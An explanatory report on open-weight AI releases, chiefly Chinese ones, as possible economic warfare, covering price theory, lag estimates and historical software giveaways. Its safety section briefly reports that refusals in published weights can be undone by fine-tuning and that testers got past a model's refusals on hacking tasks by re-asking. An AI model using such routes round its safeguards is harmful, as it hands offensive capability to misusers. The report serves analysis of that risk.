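# Open-Weight AI Releases as Economic Warfare, and What They Do to Safety Rules

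## What open weights are, and the argument to be tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most of the strongest models are not open-weight, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. Since the start of 2025, several Chinese companies, mainly DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have given away models that trail the leaders by a matter of months.

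One could read those releases as economic warfare, in which China gives away what American companies need to sell. The releases also matter for safety, because a government that restricts its own developers cannot control a foreign model that its citizens have already downloaded. Whether this reading is right depends on several separate claims.

### The terms

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the finished file holds most of what the developer paid for. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's flagship, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

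With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the developer keeps that file private. Customers get hosted access, which means they send requests to the developer's servers through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the servers send back answers. The developer can read a request, charge for it or decline it, and can close the customer's account.

A company can sell hosted access to a model and also release its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and programming interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) tried the model on the first day, at $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and described it in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* as "not yet open weights". Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the label "open-weight" described an intention until the weights were released. After the release,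 other companies could sell access to the same model from their own machines.

The term "open-weight" implies less than "open source", because the developer may keep the training data and code private and may attach conditions to the weights. RedMonk (2026) reserves "fully open" for models under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as Apache or MIT. Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the licence allows people to run the model locally, alter it and use it commercially, but requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review before offering the model to others as a service.

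Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones are too big to run on a typical home computer. The Kimi K3.1 Pro file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Only those who own or rent powerful hardware, such as companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals, can use the largest models directly. Huawei announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own Ascend chips.

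Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights. A law firm might fine-tune a downloaded model on its past contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek released its R1 model along with smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's answers. Distillation needs only the answers, so closed models can be distilled too. American labs accuse Chinese developers of copying them this way. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that the gains in Kimi K3 came from its own architecture.

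### What changes on publication

A developer that finds people misusing its closed model can monitor the traffic, run classifiers (programs that flag suspect requests), ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. These remedies work because every request passes through servers that the developer controls. Releasing the weights removes these options, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss as permanent. People can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines where nobody else sees what they ask.

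Refusals survive publication at first because the developer has trained them into the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies, which is why AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible". Testers have seldom needed to fine-tune a model to get past its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

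So a developer has to take most of its precautions against misuse before releasing the weights. Two Chinese companies took such precautions in 2026. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra security assessment, and Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system.

The provider's loss of control is a large part of what users value. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines and send no data back to the provider. It can adapt the model to its own work, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including work at AISI, also requires access to the weights.

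### The main releases

SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* identifies Llama-2-70B, released by the American company Meta in 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. The Chinese company Alibaba began publishing its Qwen models the same year and has since released them in many sizes, including some small enough to fit on a laptop. It released Qwen3 in April 2025 under the permissive Apache licence.

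DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 changed the argument. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only a few months earlier with o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the research group's studies, lists an assessment from that January which found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

The pace of releases picked up in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and said the weights would follow at the end of the month. Tunguz, a venture investor, noted that Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, three days after the launch. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) described the reaction in Silicon Valley.

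Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the company at first withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security holes than planned, then published them on 28 August. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly above Claude Fable 5 at 83.8. It remained behind the leading closed models at exploiting the vulnerabilities it found.

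Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training, followed in the autumn, and Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. American firms still publish weights too, and Amazon released those of its Ergo model on 1 December.

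### How far behind open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in published weights. At the start of December 2026 it was about three months for general ability. The most recent estimate for cybersecurity, from October, was six to seven months. The two figures differ partly because they come from different methods.

The overall figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because it puts old and new models on a common scale. The same company's Intelligence Index is the best-known ranking, but its tests change from version to version, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. For example, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on it in August, while the improved Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October.

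The lag on a given day is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as that day's best open-weight model. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the closed record to 368.

Under this definition, *s* stays fixed between open releases, so the lag grows by one day every day and drops when somebody publishes a better model. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November, and it reached 93 only because another 29 days passed. Raschka measured the lag at release and found 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Those numbers show no steady trend. They also cover only publicly available models, and a lab may have reached the same score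 earlier with a model it kept private.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the cybersecurity gap with Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines results from several hacking tests into one score. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting from those months to October gives a gap of six to seven months. By then, the best closed model had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

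Epoch AI's figure includes the seven weeks or so after Z.ai published the weights, because it counted to October. The same comparison gives roughly four to six months if it stops at the release on 28 August. That is close to what AISI found when it ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, each covering a specific hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack unaided, it matched a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed on this measure.

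Estimates of the lag vary with how it is measured, so a reader should be wary of any single number. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, after estimating about three months the previous October. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. A plausible reason is that developers can train, deliberately or not, on questions already on the internet. If so, public tests understate the lag, although this would not by itself show that the lag is growing.

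### The argument in five premises

The case that open-weight releases are economic warfare, and that they defeat safety rules, runs as follows.

1. **Giving a product away can pay the giver and hurt a rival.** A company that publishes a model for nothing may earn the money back on something else it sells, while a competitor whose main product is the model has to cut its price or lose customers.
2. **The Chinese state backs open releases partly for that reason.** "Backs" could mean that the government pays for a release, orders it or deliberately permits it. The premise is about motive as well as conduct: harm to American AI companies has to be one of the things the state is after.
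3. **The releases do cost closed labs business.** Customers who would otherwise have paid for a closed model use an open one, or use the threat of doing so to get a lower price.
4. **Published weights undo restrictions that one country imposes alone.** If a government stops its labs from releasing or exporting a capability, and a foreign developer publishes weights with the same capability a few months later, the restriction has bought those months and little else. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this view of hacking ability, and agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is too late to confine it to well-meaning users.
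5. **So such restrictions need agreement with the releasing country.** If a rule at home cannot keep a capability out of circulation, the countries whose developers publish weights have to accept the rule as well, and at present that means China above all.

The fourth and fifth premises could hold even if the first three were false, because a downloaded model works the same way whatever its publisher hoped to gain. The first three affect the chances of agreement between governments. A government that permits open releases out of indifference might give them up for little in return, whereas one that benefits from them, or from the damage they do to a rival, would want more.

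## Why a firm gives away a product: making a complement cheap

The first premise, that a firm can profit and hurt a rival by giving a product away, rests on ordinary price theory. Whether it holds in a given case depends on how good the free product is and on who else sells the product the firm hopes to make money from.

### Complements and substitutes

Two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with petrol and cars, and substitutes if it lowers that demand, as with chicken and beef. Economists measure this with cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold of one good divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. If a 10% cut in the price of a model led customers to rent 5% more computing, the elasticity would be −0.5.

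An open-weight model is a substitute for a closed model and a complement to the computing that runs it. The same release can therefore help a cloud company and hurt a closed lab.

Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, used this distinction to explain why profit-seeking companies paid programmers to write free software. His essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his blog Joel on Software, starts from the rule that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, increase demand for hotel rooms there. A company should therefore want its complements to be as cheap as possible. The lowest price that can last is the "commodity price", which arises when many competitors sell goods that buyers cannot tell apart. So a company gains by encouraging this competition among sellers of its complements, because it can then sell more of its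 own product and charge more for it. Spolsky's advice was to "commoditize your complements". *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the website gwern.net, suggests that he probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

Spolsky used "price" to mean everything a user spends on a product, including the time needed to install it and retrain staff. A free program can be expensive in this sense, which limits what a giveaway can achieve.

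### A worked example

Suppose that buyers need one AI model and one computing service to run it on, and that neither is any use alone. The number of bundles they buy is

Q = 100 − (price of model + price of service)

and neither product costs anything to run. One company has a monopoly on the model and another has a monopoly on the service.

The service seller's profit is its price times Q. Given the model price, the service seller earns the most by subtracting that price from 100 and charging half the result. The model seller does the same with the service price. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. The bundle then costs 66.7, buyers take 33.3 bundles, and each company earns 1,111. Buyers' surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, is Q²/2, or 556.

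If an equally good model becomes available for free, the service seller raises its price to 50, sells 50 bundles and earns 2,500. That is 1,389 more than before, so it would pay up to that much to have the free model created. The model seller loses the entire 1,111 it was earning, and buyers' surplus rises to 1,250.

The service seller gains more than the model seller loses because two monopolists who set prices separately charge more than would maximize their combined profit. Each ignores the sales the other loses because of its mark-up. Antoine Augustin Cournot showed this in 1838 using copper and zinc, which are combined to make brass. The effect is now called double marginalization, and *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* traces it to his chapter on complementary goods. When the model is free, only one mark-up remains, so the bundle gets cheaper and total profit rises from 2,222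 to 2,500.

The choice of 100 doesn't matter. *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006) treats the general case Q = a − b × (sum of the two prices). Each monopolist charges a/3b and sells a/3, so it earns a²/9b. (The article prints a²/3b, which must be a slip.) If one product is free, the seller of the other earns a²/4b, which is 2.25 times its earlier profit whatever the size of the market.

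The service seller could instead buy the model company, and any price between 1,111 and 1,389 would leave both sets of owners better off than as separate monopolists. But a service seller that can build its own model for, say, 400 has no reason to offer more than that. *One-Way Essential Complements* (Chen and Nalebuff, 2006) makes this point about Microsoft, which gave away Internet Explorer to compete with Netscape's browser. A credible threat to release a free product can lower a rival's value even before the release.

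In Chen and Nalebuff's case, unlike the example above, one good is useful without the other. In this respect it is closer to AI, since computing is useful without a language model but a language model needs computing. They assume that there are no production costs and that buyers' valuations of the two goods are independent, spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the essential good and from 0 to some maximum λ for the add-on. If λ is at most 2/3, the seller of the essential good earns as much by giving away its own version of the add-on as it would by owning both monopolies. Above 2/3, an owner of both monopolies would charge for the add-on, but giving it away remains nearly as profitable until λ passes 1, where the add-on is worth as much as the essential good. A frontier AI model may well be worth more to its users than the computing it runs on, so a cloud company cannot count on earning nearly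 as much by giving its model away.

### When the gift does not pay

The example has only one service seller. Suppose instead that ten sellers each have a tenth of the buyers tied to them, so they do not compete on price. Prices stay the same, but each seller now gains only 139 from a free model. If the model costs 500 to create, no seller will pay for it alone, even though together they would gain 1,389. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, expected this free-rider problem to keep corporate subsidies for open-source projects small unless the companies that benefit form a consortium.

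Price competition among service sellers hurts the firm giving away the model more than a small market share does. If sellers undercut one another until the service sells at cost, which is zero in this example, a model monopolist can charge 50 and collect the full 2,500. Making the model free eliminates that revenue, but none of it goes to the service sellers. Buyers take 100 bundles for nothing and gain a surplus of 5,000. Spolsky accused Sun Microsystems of making this mistake, asking the company, "when the music stops, where are you going to sit down?" Sun sold computers but promoted both free software and the Java language, which let the same program run on any maker's machine.

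Publishing an AI model's weights can itself create competition in hosting, because anyone with enough chips can host them, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may host it. Suppose *n* companies host the free model, each chooses how much capacity to offer, and the price settles where buyers take all of it. Each company then earns (100/(n + 1))². With two hosts, each earns 1,111, the same as the giver earned when it shared the market with a model monopolist. One equally capable rival host therefore cancels the whole gain from giving the model away, even before counting what the model cost to make. With three hosts, each earns 625, and the giver would have done better to leave the model monopoly alone.

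This matters for the Chinese developers because hosting is the most obvious thing for them to sell. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. To profit, Alibaba needs something other hosts lack, such as cheaper computing, customers who already keep their data with it, or a licence that restricts competitors.

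The free product may also be too weak to push the paid model's price to zero. Suppose every buyer values the paid model at 10 more than the free one. The model seller can still charge 10, and the service seller's best price becomes 45. The service seller sells 45 bundles and earns 2,025, while the model seller earns 450, down from 1,111. If buyers value the paid model at 33.3 or more above the free one, the free model changes nothing, because the model seller was already charging only 33.3.

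| Case | Model price | Service price | Bundles sold | Model seller earns | Giver earns | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two monopolists, no free model | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
| Equal free model, one service seller | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Equal free model, two hosts | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| Equal free model, three hosts | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 625 | 2,813 |
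| Equal free model, service sold at cost | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Free model worth 10 less than the paid one | 10 | 45 | 45 | 450 | 2,025 | 1,013 |

The "giver" is the service seller that pays for the free model, and its earnings are before that expense.

Switching costs protect the paid model, as a quality lead does. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and everything worked, so hard drives were a commodity. But he had not switched to the Mozilla browser, which had every feature he wanted, because he was too used to one keyboard shortcut in his old browser. A company that has built its software around one AI model faces larger switching costs than that, though how large has to be judged from what customers have done.

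In every row with an equally good free model, the closed seller loses everything, whether or not the firm giving the model away profits from the release.

### Three motives that look alike

A company might publish a model to raise demand for something else it sells, to take away a rival's profit, or to make its own technology the standard. Outsiders can't tell which motive it had from the release itself or from the losses of a company that sells closed models.

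The service seller in the example wants to raise demand. It gains 1,389 because the bundle has become cheaper, and the harm to the model seller is incidental. If a third company released an equally good model first, the service seller would welcome it and could save its own money. One sign of this motive is that a firm is willing to support other people's free models and stops paying for its own once theirs are good enough.

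A company that sells no computing service earns nothing in this market by releasing a free model, yet the release still costs the rival model seller 1,111. The release makes commercial sense only if the rival would have used that money against the company, perhaps to enter its main market or to train the next model. Lerner and Tirole suggest something similar when they remark that Sun might benefit from a weaker Microsoft. The return is uncertain and slow, and there may be none if investors replace the rival's lost income. A private firm therefore has to be quite sure of the threat before it spends heavily on removing it. A government, however, may count the rival's loss as a benefit in itself.

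A firm that wants to set a standard cares which free model people use. It hopes that they will build tools around its own model and later buy products that fit, so it loses if they choose an equally good free model from someone else. Xu and colleagues explain that a company that adapts an AI model becomes attached to it by learning where it fails and how to get good results from it, since some of that knowledge is useless with another model. They cite a count by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen in August 2026. The count covers published models and does not directly measure sales.

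Openness can also make a would-be standard more attractive to developers, who hesitate to build on a product whose owner may later raise the price. Lerner and Tirole note that a company that has released its platform under a permissive licence cannot do this, so it has less reason to squeeze the firms that make complements for it.

These motives can coexist in one company, and its managers may not know which matters most. Spolsky explained Netscape's decision to open its browser as an attempt to stop Microsoft from controlling the web. He then conceded that the company more likely had no plan, and that its programmers had stumbled on a scheme that happened to suit it. Anyone who infers a strategy from a release, including a Chinese one, also risks seeing a plan where there was none.

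### Which firms release

Lerner and Tirole give two conditions for a profitable release. The company must expect to earn more on a complementary product, and that extra profit must exceed what it could have earned by selling the product it gives away. A firm that is too small to compete in the product's market, or is falling behind the leader, gives up little by releasing it. On this account, the companies most tempted to publish an AI model are those that could not have sold it for much. Lerner and Tirole drew on four open-source projects (Apache, Linux, Perl and Sendmail) and offered no formal model of their own.

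Language-model releases up to early 2024 fit this fairly well. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared each new model with the best open one on a benchmark scored out of 100. When a model's lead was ten points larger, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. This is the direction one would expect, since a developer with a clear lead has more to sell. But it is a correlation in a small, young industry, and it predates the Chinese releases at issue here.

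Habibi reaches a different result about size. In his formal model, a firm publishes its technology so that outsiders will improve it, then uses the improved version in its own applications. A firm with few applications prefers to sell access for immediate income. One that owns most of the applications doesn't need outside help, because its own resources far exceed what the community adds. The firms most likely to publish have a large but not dominant share of the applications. This is compatible with Lerner and Tirole's claim about small firms, which concerns a firm's share of the market for the released product rather than its share of the applications built on it. A company that trails in models and has many products that can use them has both reasons to publish.

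A firm may change how open it is over time. In Xu and colleagues' formal model, an established developer sets a fee and a degree of openness, knowing that a competitor will arrive in the next period. Greater openness makes the developer's AI model easier to adapt, but some of the published tools and know-how also make the competitor's easier to adopt. If customers learn little that is specific to the developer's AI model, the developer does best by being fully open, charging a high fee and losing them later. If they learn somewhat more, it does better to restrict openness to keep them. If they learn a lot, it lowers its fee and restricts openness less. Because the developer charges for use in every case, this is closer to Alibaba's paid hosting than to giving a file away and selling something unrelated. The analysis still helps explain such changes in openness. Meta, for example, published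 its Llama weights through 2025 and then kept its 2026 model Muse Spark closed.

### Whether the paid product survives

The worked example covers a single moment, and a closed seller may have ways to fight back. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition over time between Windows and Linux. A new group of users arrives in each period, and each user either buys Windows or downloads Linux for free. Both systems become more valuable as more people use them, because users report faults and other firms write programs for them. Each user adds more to Linux's value than to that of Windows, but Windows starts ahead. No one will pay more for Windows than its lead over Linux is worth to them, the same cap as in the example where the paid model was better by 10.

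If Microsoft set its price to maximise current profit, Linux would eventually overtake it. If it planned ahead, it would charge less, keep enough users to preserve its lead, and stay in the market however fast Linux improved, though it would earn less than a monopolist. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat took this as an answer to enthusiasts who thought a free product with many contributors was bound to win.

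In this analysis, Windows survives competition from Linux only under certain conditions, which AI may not meet. Windows has to leave the market if the benefit of past sales fades too fast, and a fixed development cost in each period makes its exit more likely. It can also fail if enough buyers who would have preferred it commit to Linux, as a government might require its offices to do. Closed AI labs look more exposed than Microsoft was, since they must pay for a new model every few months and last year's users do little to protect them once a better one appears.

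Economides and Katsamakas also find that the closed product tends to win, though for another reason. They model a platform, such as an operating system, and an application that runs on it, assuming linear demand and zero production costs. The owner of a closed platform can charge application makers a fee or pay them a subsidy, while an open platform is free to everyone but takes some effort to adopt. An application maker earns more on the open platform than on the closed one if adoption is easy, so it has a reason to support the open one. When adoption is hard, the application maker can even profit from subsidising users. The paper gives IBM's backing of Linux as an example.

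When the two systems compete directly, the closed one usually has the larger market share and the higher profit, because its owner can consider the application when pricing the platform. If buyers hardly see the systems as substitutes, the closed one sells more even with no switching cost, as long as demand for the open system at zero prices is less than two-thirds of demand for the closed one. A company that owns both the closed platform and its application, roughly like a closed lab that sells its own coding agent or chat app, does better still. It loses only to an open system that would attract more users if everything were free.

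The advantage disappears as the systems become close substitutes. When they are close substitutes and separate firms sell the closed platform and its application, the open platform sells more unless it is very hard to adopt. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether customers see Kimi or Qwen as interchangeable with Claude or GPT for their work.

In their model of two competing systems, Economides and Katsamakas leave out fixed costs and the possibility that a firm is driven from the market, and they take each platform's quality as given. These omissions are serious for a closed AI lab because it needs current profit to pay for its next model. If a free rival holds down its price for long enough, the lab may be unable to afford the lead that lets it charge anything.

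## Software firms that opened a product to weaken a rival

Since the 1990s, software companies have repeatedly given away the kind of product a competitor was selling, with very different results. The six best-known cases involve IBM, Microsoft and Netscape, Sun, Google (twice) and Meta. None shows clearly how well the tactic worked, because recessions, lawsuits and better products coincided with the giveaways, and the companies seldom published what a giveaway cost them.

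### IBM and Linux

Linux is an operating system that the Finnish student Linus Torvalds first released in 1991 and that thousands of programmers have since extended. IBM's contribution was mostly its programmers' work, along with the reassurance that a large supplier stood behind a free product. In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, announced that the company would spend about $1 billion on Linux the following year.

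IBM supported free software but earned its money from other products and services. Services brought in about $33 billion of its $88 billion revenue in 2000, and it also sold servers, databases and other business software. *Laws of Tech* reproduces Spolsky's explanation that IBM was becoming a consulting company and wanted the software its consultants installed to be cheap. This fits only part of the business, because IBM still charged for its DB2 database and for WebSphere, which companies use to run web applications. It supported free software mainly in the layers underneath. The programmer Eric Raymond thought one of these, the free web server Apache, improved the market for products like WebSphere.

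Linux competed on servers with Microsoft's Windows and with Sun's Solaris, which ran on Sun's own expensive machines. Sun suffered more than Microsoft. Its revenue fell from about $18 billion in the year to June 2001 to about $11 billion in the year to June 2009, when it lost more than $2 billion. The dot-com crash explains much of the early fall, but customers who had once needed Sun's machines could also run Linux on cheap Intel ones. Microsoft's server business kept growing, and its revenue reached about $14 billion in the year to June 2009.

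Bill Zeitler, who ran IBM's server business, said in January 2002 that the company had already recovered nearly all of the $1 billion through sales of systems and software, though some of those sales would presumably have happened anyway. Some of the value IBM had helped create went to Red Hat, which built the leading business in selling and supporting Linux. IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019.

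### Microsoft, Netscape and the browser

Netscape's Navigator was the dominant web browser in 1995. Businesses paid about $50 a copy, many individuals used it for free, and Netscape hoped to earn more from server software, which sends out the pages that browsers display.

Microsoft's main concern was Windows. In a May 1995 memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", Bill Gates warned that Netscape was trying to "commoditize the underlying operating system". If programmers wrote for the browser, their programs would run on any computer that had one, and buyers would have less reason to choose Windows. Microsoft responded by making Internet Explorer free for everyone, including the business users whom Netscape charged. According to *Laws of Tech*, this removed a major source of Netscape's revenue.

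Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who heard the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, found in 1999 that the company had spent more than $100 million a year since 1995 on its free browser, Internet Explorer. The browser's team had grown from five or six developers to more than a thousand. Early versions were poor, but by 1997 many reviewers thought Internet Explorer was at least as good as Navigator. Jackson also found that Microsoft had used contracts and technical restrictions to keep Navigator off new computers and away from internet providers' customers.

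Navigator's share of browser use fell from about four-fifths in early 1996 to about half by late summer 1998. The price was only one of the causes, along with the improved product and the contracts.

Netscape lost $88 million in the last quarter of 1997. In January 1998 it made Navigator free for everyone and announced that it would publish the browser's source code, which it did in March under the name Mozilla. Netscape had already lost most of its ability to charge for the browser before giving it away. Its server business offered little help, because Apache was free and ran nearly half of all websites, and Microsoft included a web server with Windows NT. In November 1998 Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL for $4.2 billion in shares.

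The published code didn't produce a competitive browser in time. The Mozilla programmers decided to rewrite most of it, and Netscape 6, the first Netscape browser built on the new code, came out only in November 2000. By 2003 more than 90% of people browsing the web used Internet Explorer. Raymond nonetheless called the code release a success because he, like Spolsky, thought its purpose was to stop Microsoft from controlling the web.

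Events after Netscape's collapse give that view some support. AOL shut its browser division in 2003 and put $2 million into a new Mozilla Foundation, which released Firefox the next year. By late 2009 Firefox accounted for roughly 30% of browsing. Most of Mozilla's income came from Google, which paid to have Firefox send it searches. The browser built from Netscape's code eventually took users from Microsoft, but Netscape's owners gained nothing from it.

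Microsoft's victory wasn't permanent either. With Netscape beaten, Microsoft took five years to follow Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, with version 7. It also paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to settle Netscape's antitrust claims.

### Sun and OpenOffice

Sun bought the German software company Star Division in 1999 for a reported $73.5 million. The next year it published the source code of Star Division's office suite as OpenOffice.org. The obvious target was Microsoft Office, which brought in more than $9 billion a year in the early 2000s.

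Spolsky thought Sun wanted cheap software so that it could sell more hardware. But OpenOffice also ran on Windows, where most of its users were. A company that dropped Microsoft Office could keep its existing computers and had no new reason to buy one from Sun. The free software complemented every computer maker's hardware, and Sun had a small share of the hardware market.

Simon Phipps, who later ran Sun's open-source programme, gave a more ordinary reason for the purchase. He said Sun had about 42,000 employees, nearly all of whom needed a Windows laptop beside their Unix workstation, and that buying Star Division cost less than buying them all Microsoft licences. The reported price comes to $1,750 per employee, several times the list price of Office, so his explanation works only if the comparison also includes Windows, the laptops or several years of upgrades. Still, his account shows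 that a company can have its own use for a product before it thinks of using it against a rival.

OpenOffice found many users. In early 2010 the German firm Webmasterpro checked website visitors' computers for fonts that office programs install, and found OpenOffice or a closely related program on about 21% of German machines and 9% of American ones. Many of those machines also had Microsoft Office. The Microsoft division that sold Office took in about $19 billion in the year to June 2009, roughly twice what it took in at the start of the decade.

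Habit and file formats kept businesses on Office. A business that switched had to retrain staff, rebuild its spreadsheet macros and risk customers' documents not opening correctly. In 2003 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, flew to Munich to offer the city government a discount, but the city chose Linux and later adopted OpenOffice. In 2017 its council voted to return to Windows. A free alternative can lower the price a customer pays even if the customer never adopts it, but Office's revenue and the number of installed copies don't show how often that happened.

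Sun's largest known return from its long fight with Microsoft was a $1.95 billion settlement in 2004, which covered antitrust and patent disputes. Oracle bought Sun for $7.4 billion in January 2010. Many OpenOffice developers left that autumn to build their own version, LibreOffice, and Oracle gave the original to the Apache Software Foundation in 2011.

### Google and Android

Google bought a start-up called Android in 2005, reportedly for about $50 million, and announced a free operating system for phones in November 2007. Phone makers were then paying Microsoft for Windows Mobile or using Symbian, which Nokia dominated. Before any Android phone was on sale, Kleppmann (2008) explained in *The economic case for open source (for Google, Nokia etc.)* why Google would give the system away. Google wanted to sell advertising on mobile websites, and people needed a phone with an operating system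 and a browser to see it. His other example was Nokia, which paid for open software on its internet tablets because it sold the hardware.

Google's plan worked, unlike Nokia's. Android ran 4% of the smartphones sold in 2009 and about 80% of those sold in 2014, according to the research firm Gartner. Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013, and Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase two years later. Apple, which kept its software closed and sold expensive phones, remained very profitable. In 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's use of Java, told a court that Android had earned Google $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit.

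Google never needed to make money from Android itself. Phone makers could change the published code as they liked, but they needed Google's permission to include the Play Store, Maps, Gmail or YouTube, whose code Google had not published. The European Commission found in 2018 that Google required manufacturers who wanted the Play Store to install Google Search and the Chrome browser as well, and to promise not to sell phones running versions of Android that Google had not approved. It fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

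Those conditions mattered because a phone without popular apps is hard to sell outside China. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone that used Alibaba's operating system, which Google regarded as an incompatible version of Android. Alibaba said Google had threatened to stop working with Acer. Huawei lost access to Google's apps in 2019, when the US government restricted American companies' dealings with it. Huawei could still use the published Android code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed, partly because its new phones lacked Google's apps and partly because later American rules cut off its supply of chips.

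Over time, Google also moved many of the features that apps rely on, such as finding a phone's location and delivering notifications, out of Android's published code and into a closed package called Google Play Services. Outsiders who copied the published code therefore got a less complete system each year, even though Google never withdrew anything it had released.

### Google and Kubernetes

Large websites run as many small programs, each packed into a "container" with the files it needs to run on any machine. Kubernetes assigns each container to a machine and restarts those that fail. Google published it in 2014, drawing on experience with its internal system Borg, and gave control of it to a new industry foundation the next year. Craig McLuckie, a co-founder of Kubernetes, recalled that a senior Google executive had asked in disbelief whether the team really wanted to publish something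 so close to one of the company's main competitive advantages.

Amazon had the most to lose, because it had started renting out computing power in 2006 and led the market by a wide margin. A customer who built software around Amazon's own tools would have to rewrite much of it to leave, while software built for Kubernetes could move more easily to Google's cloud. Giving Kubernetes away therefore made it easier to switch providers, whereas giving Android away had pushed down the price of an operating system.

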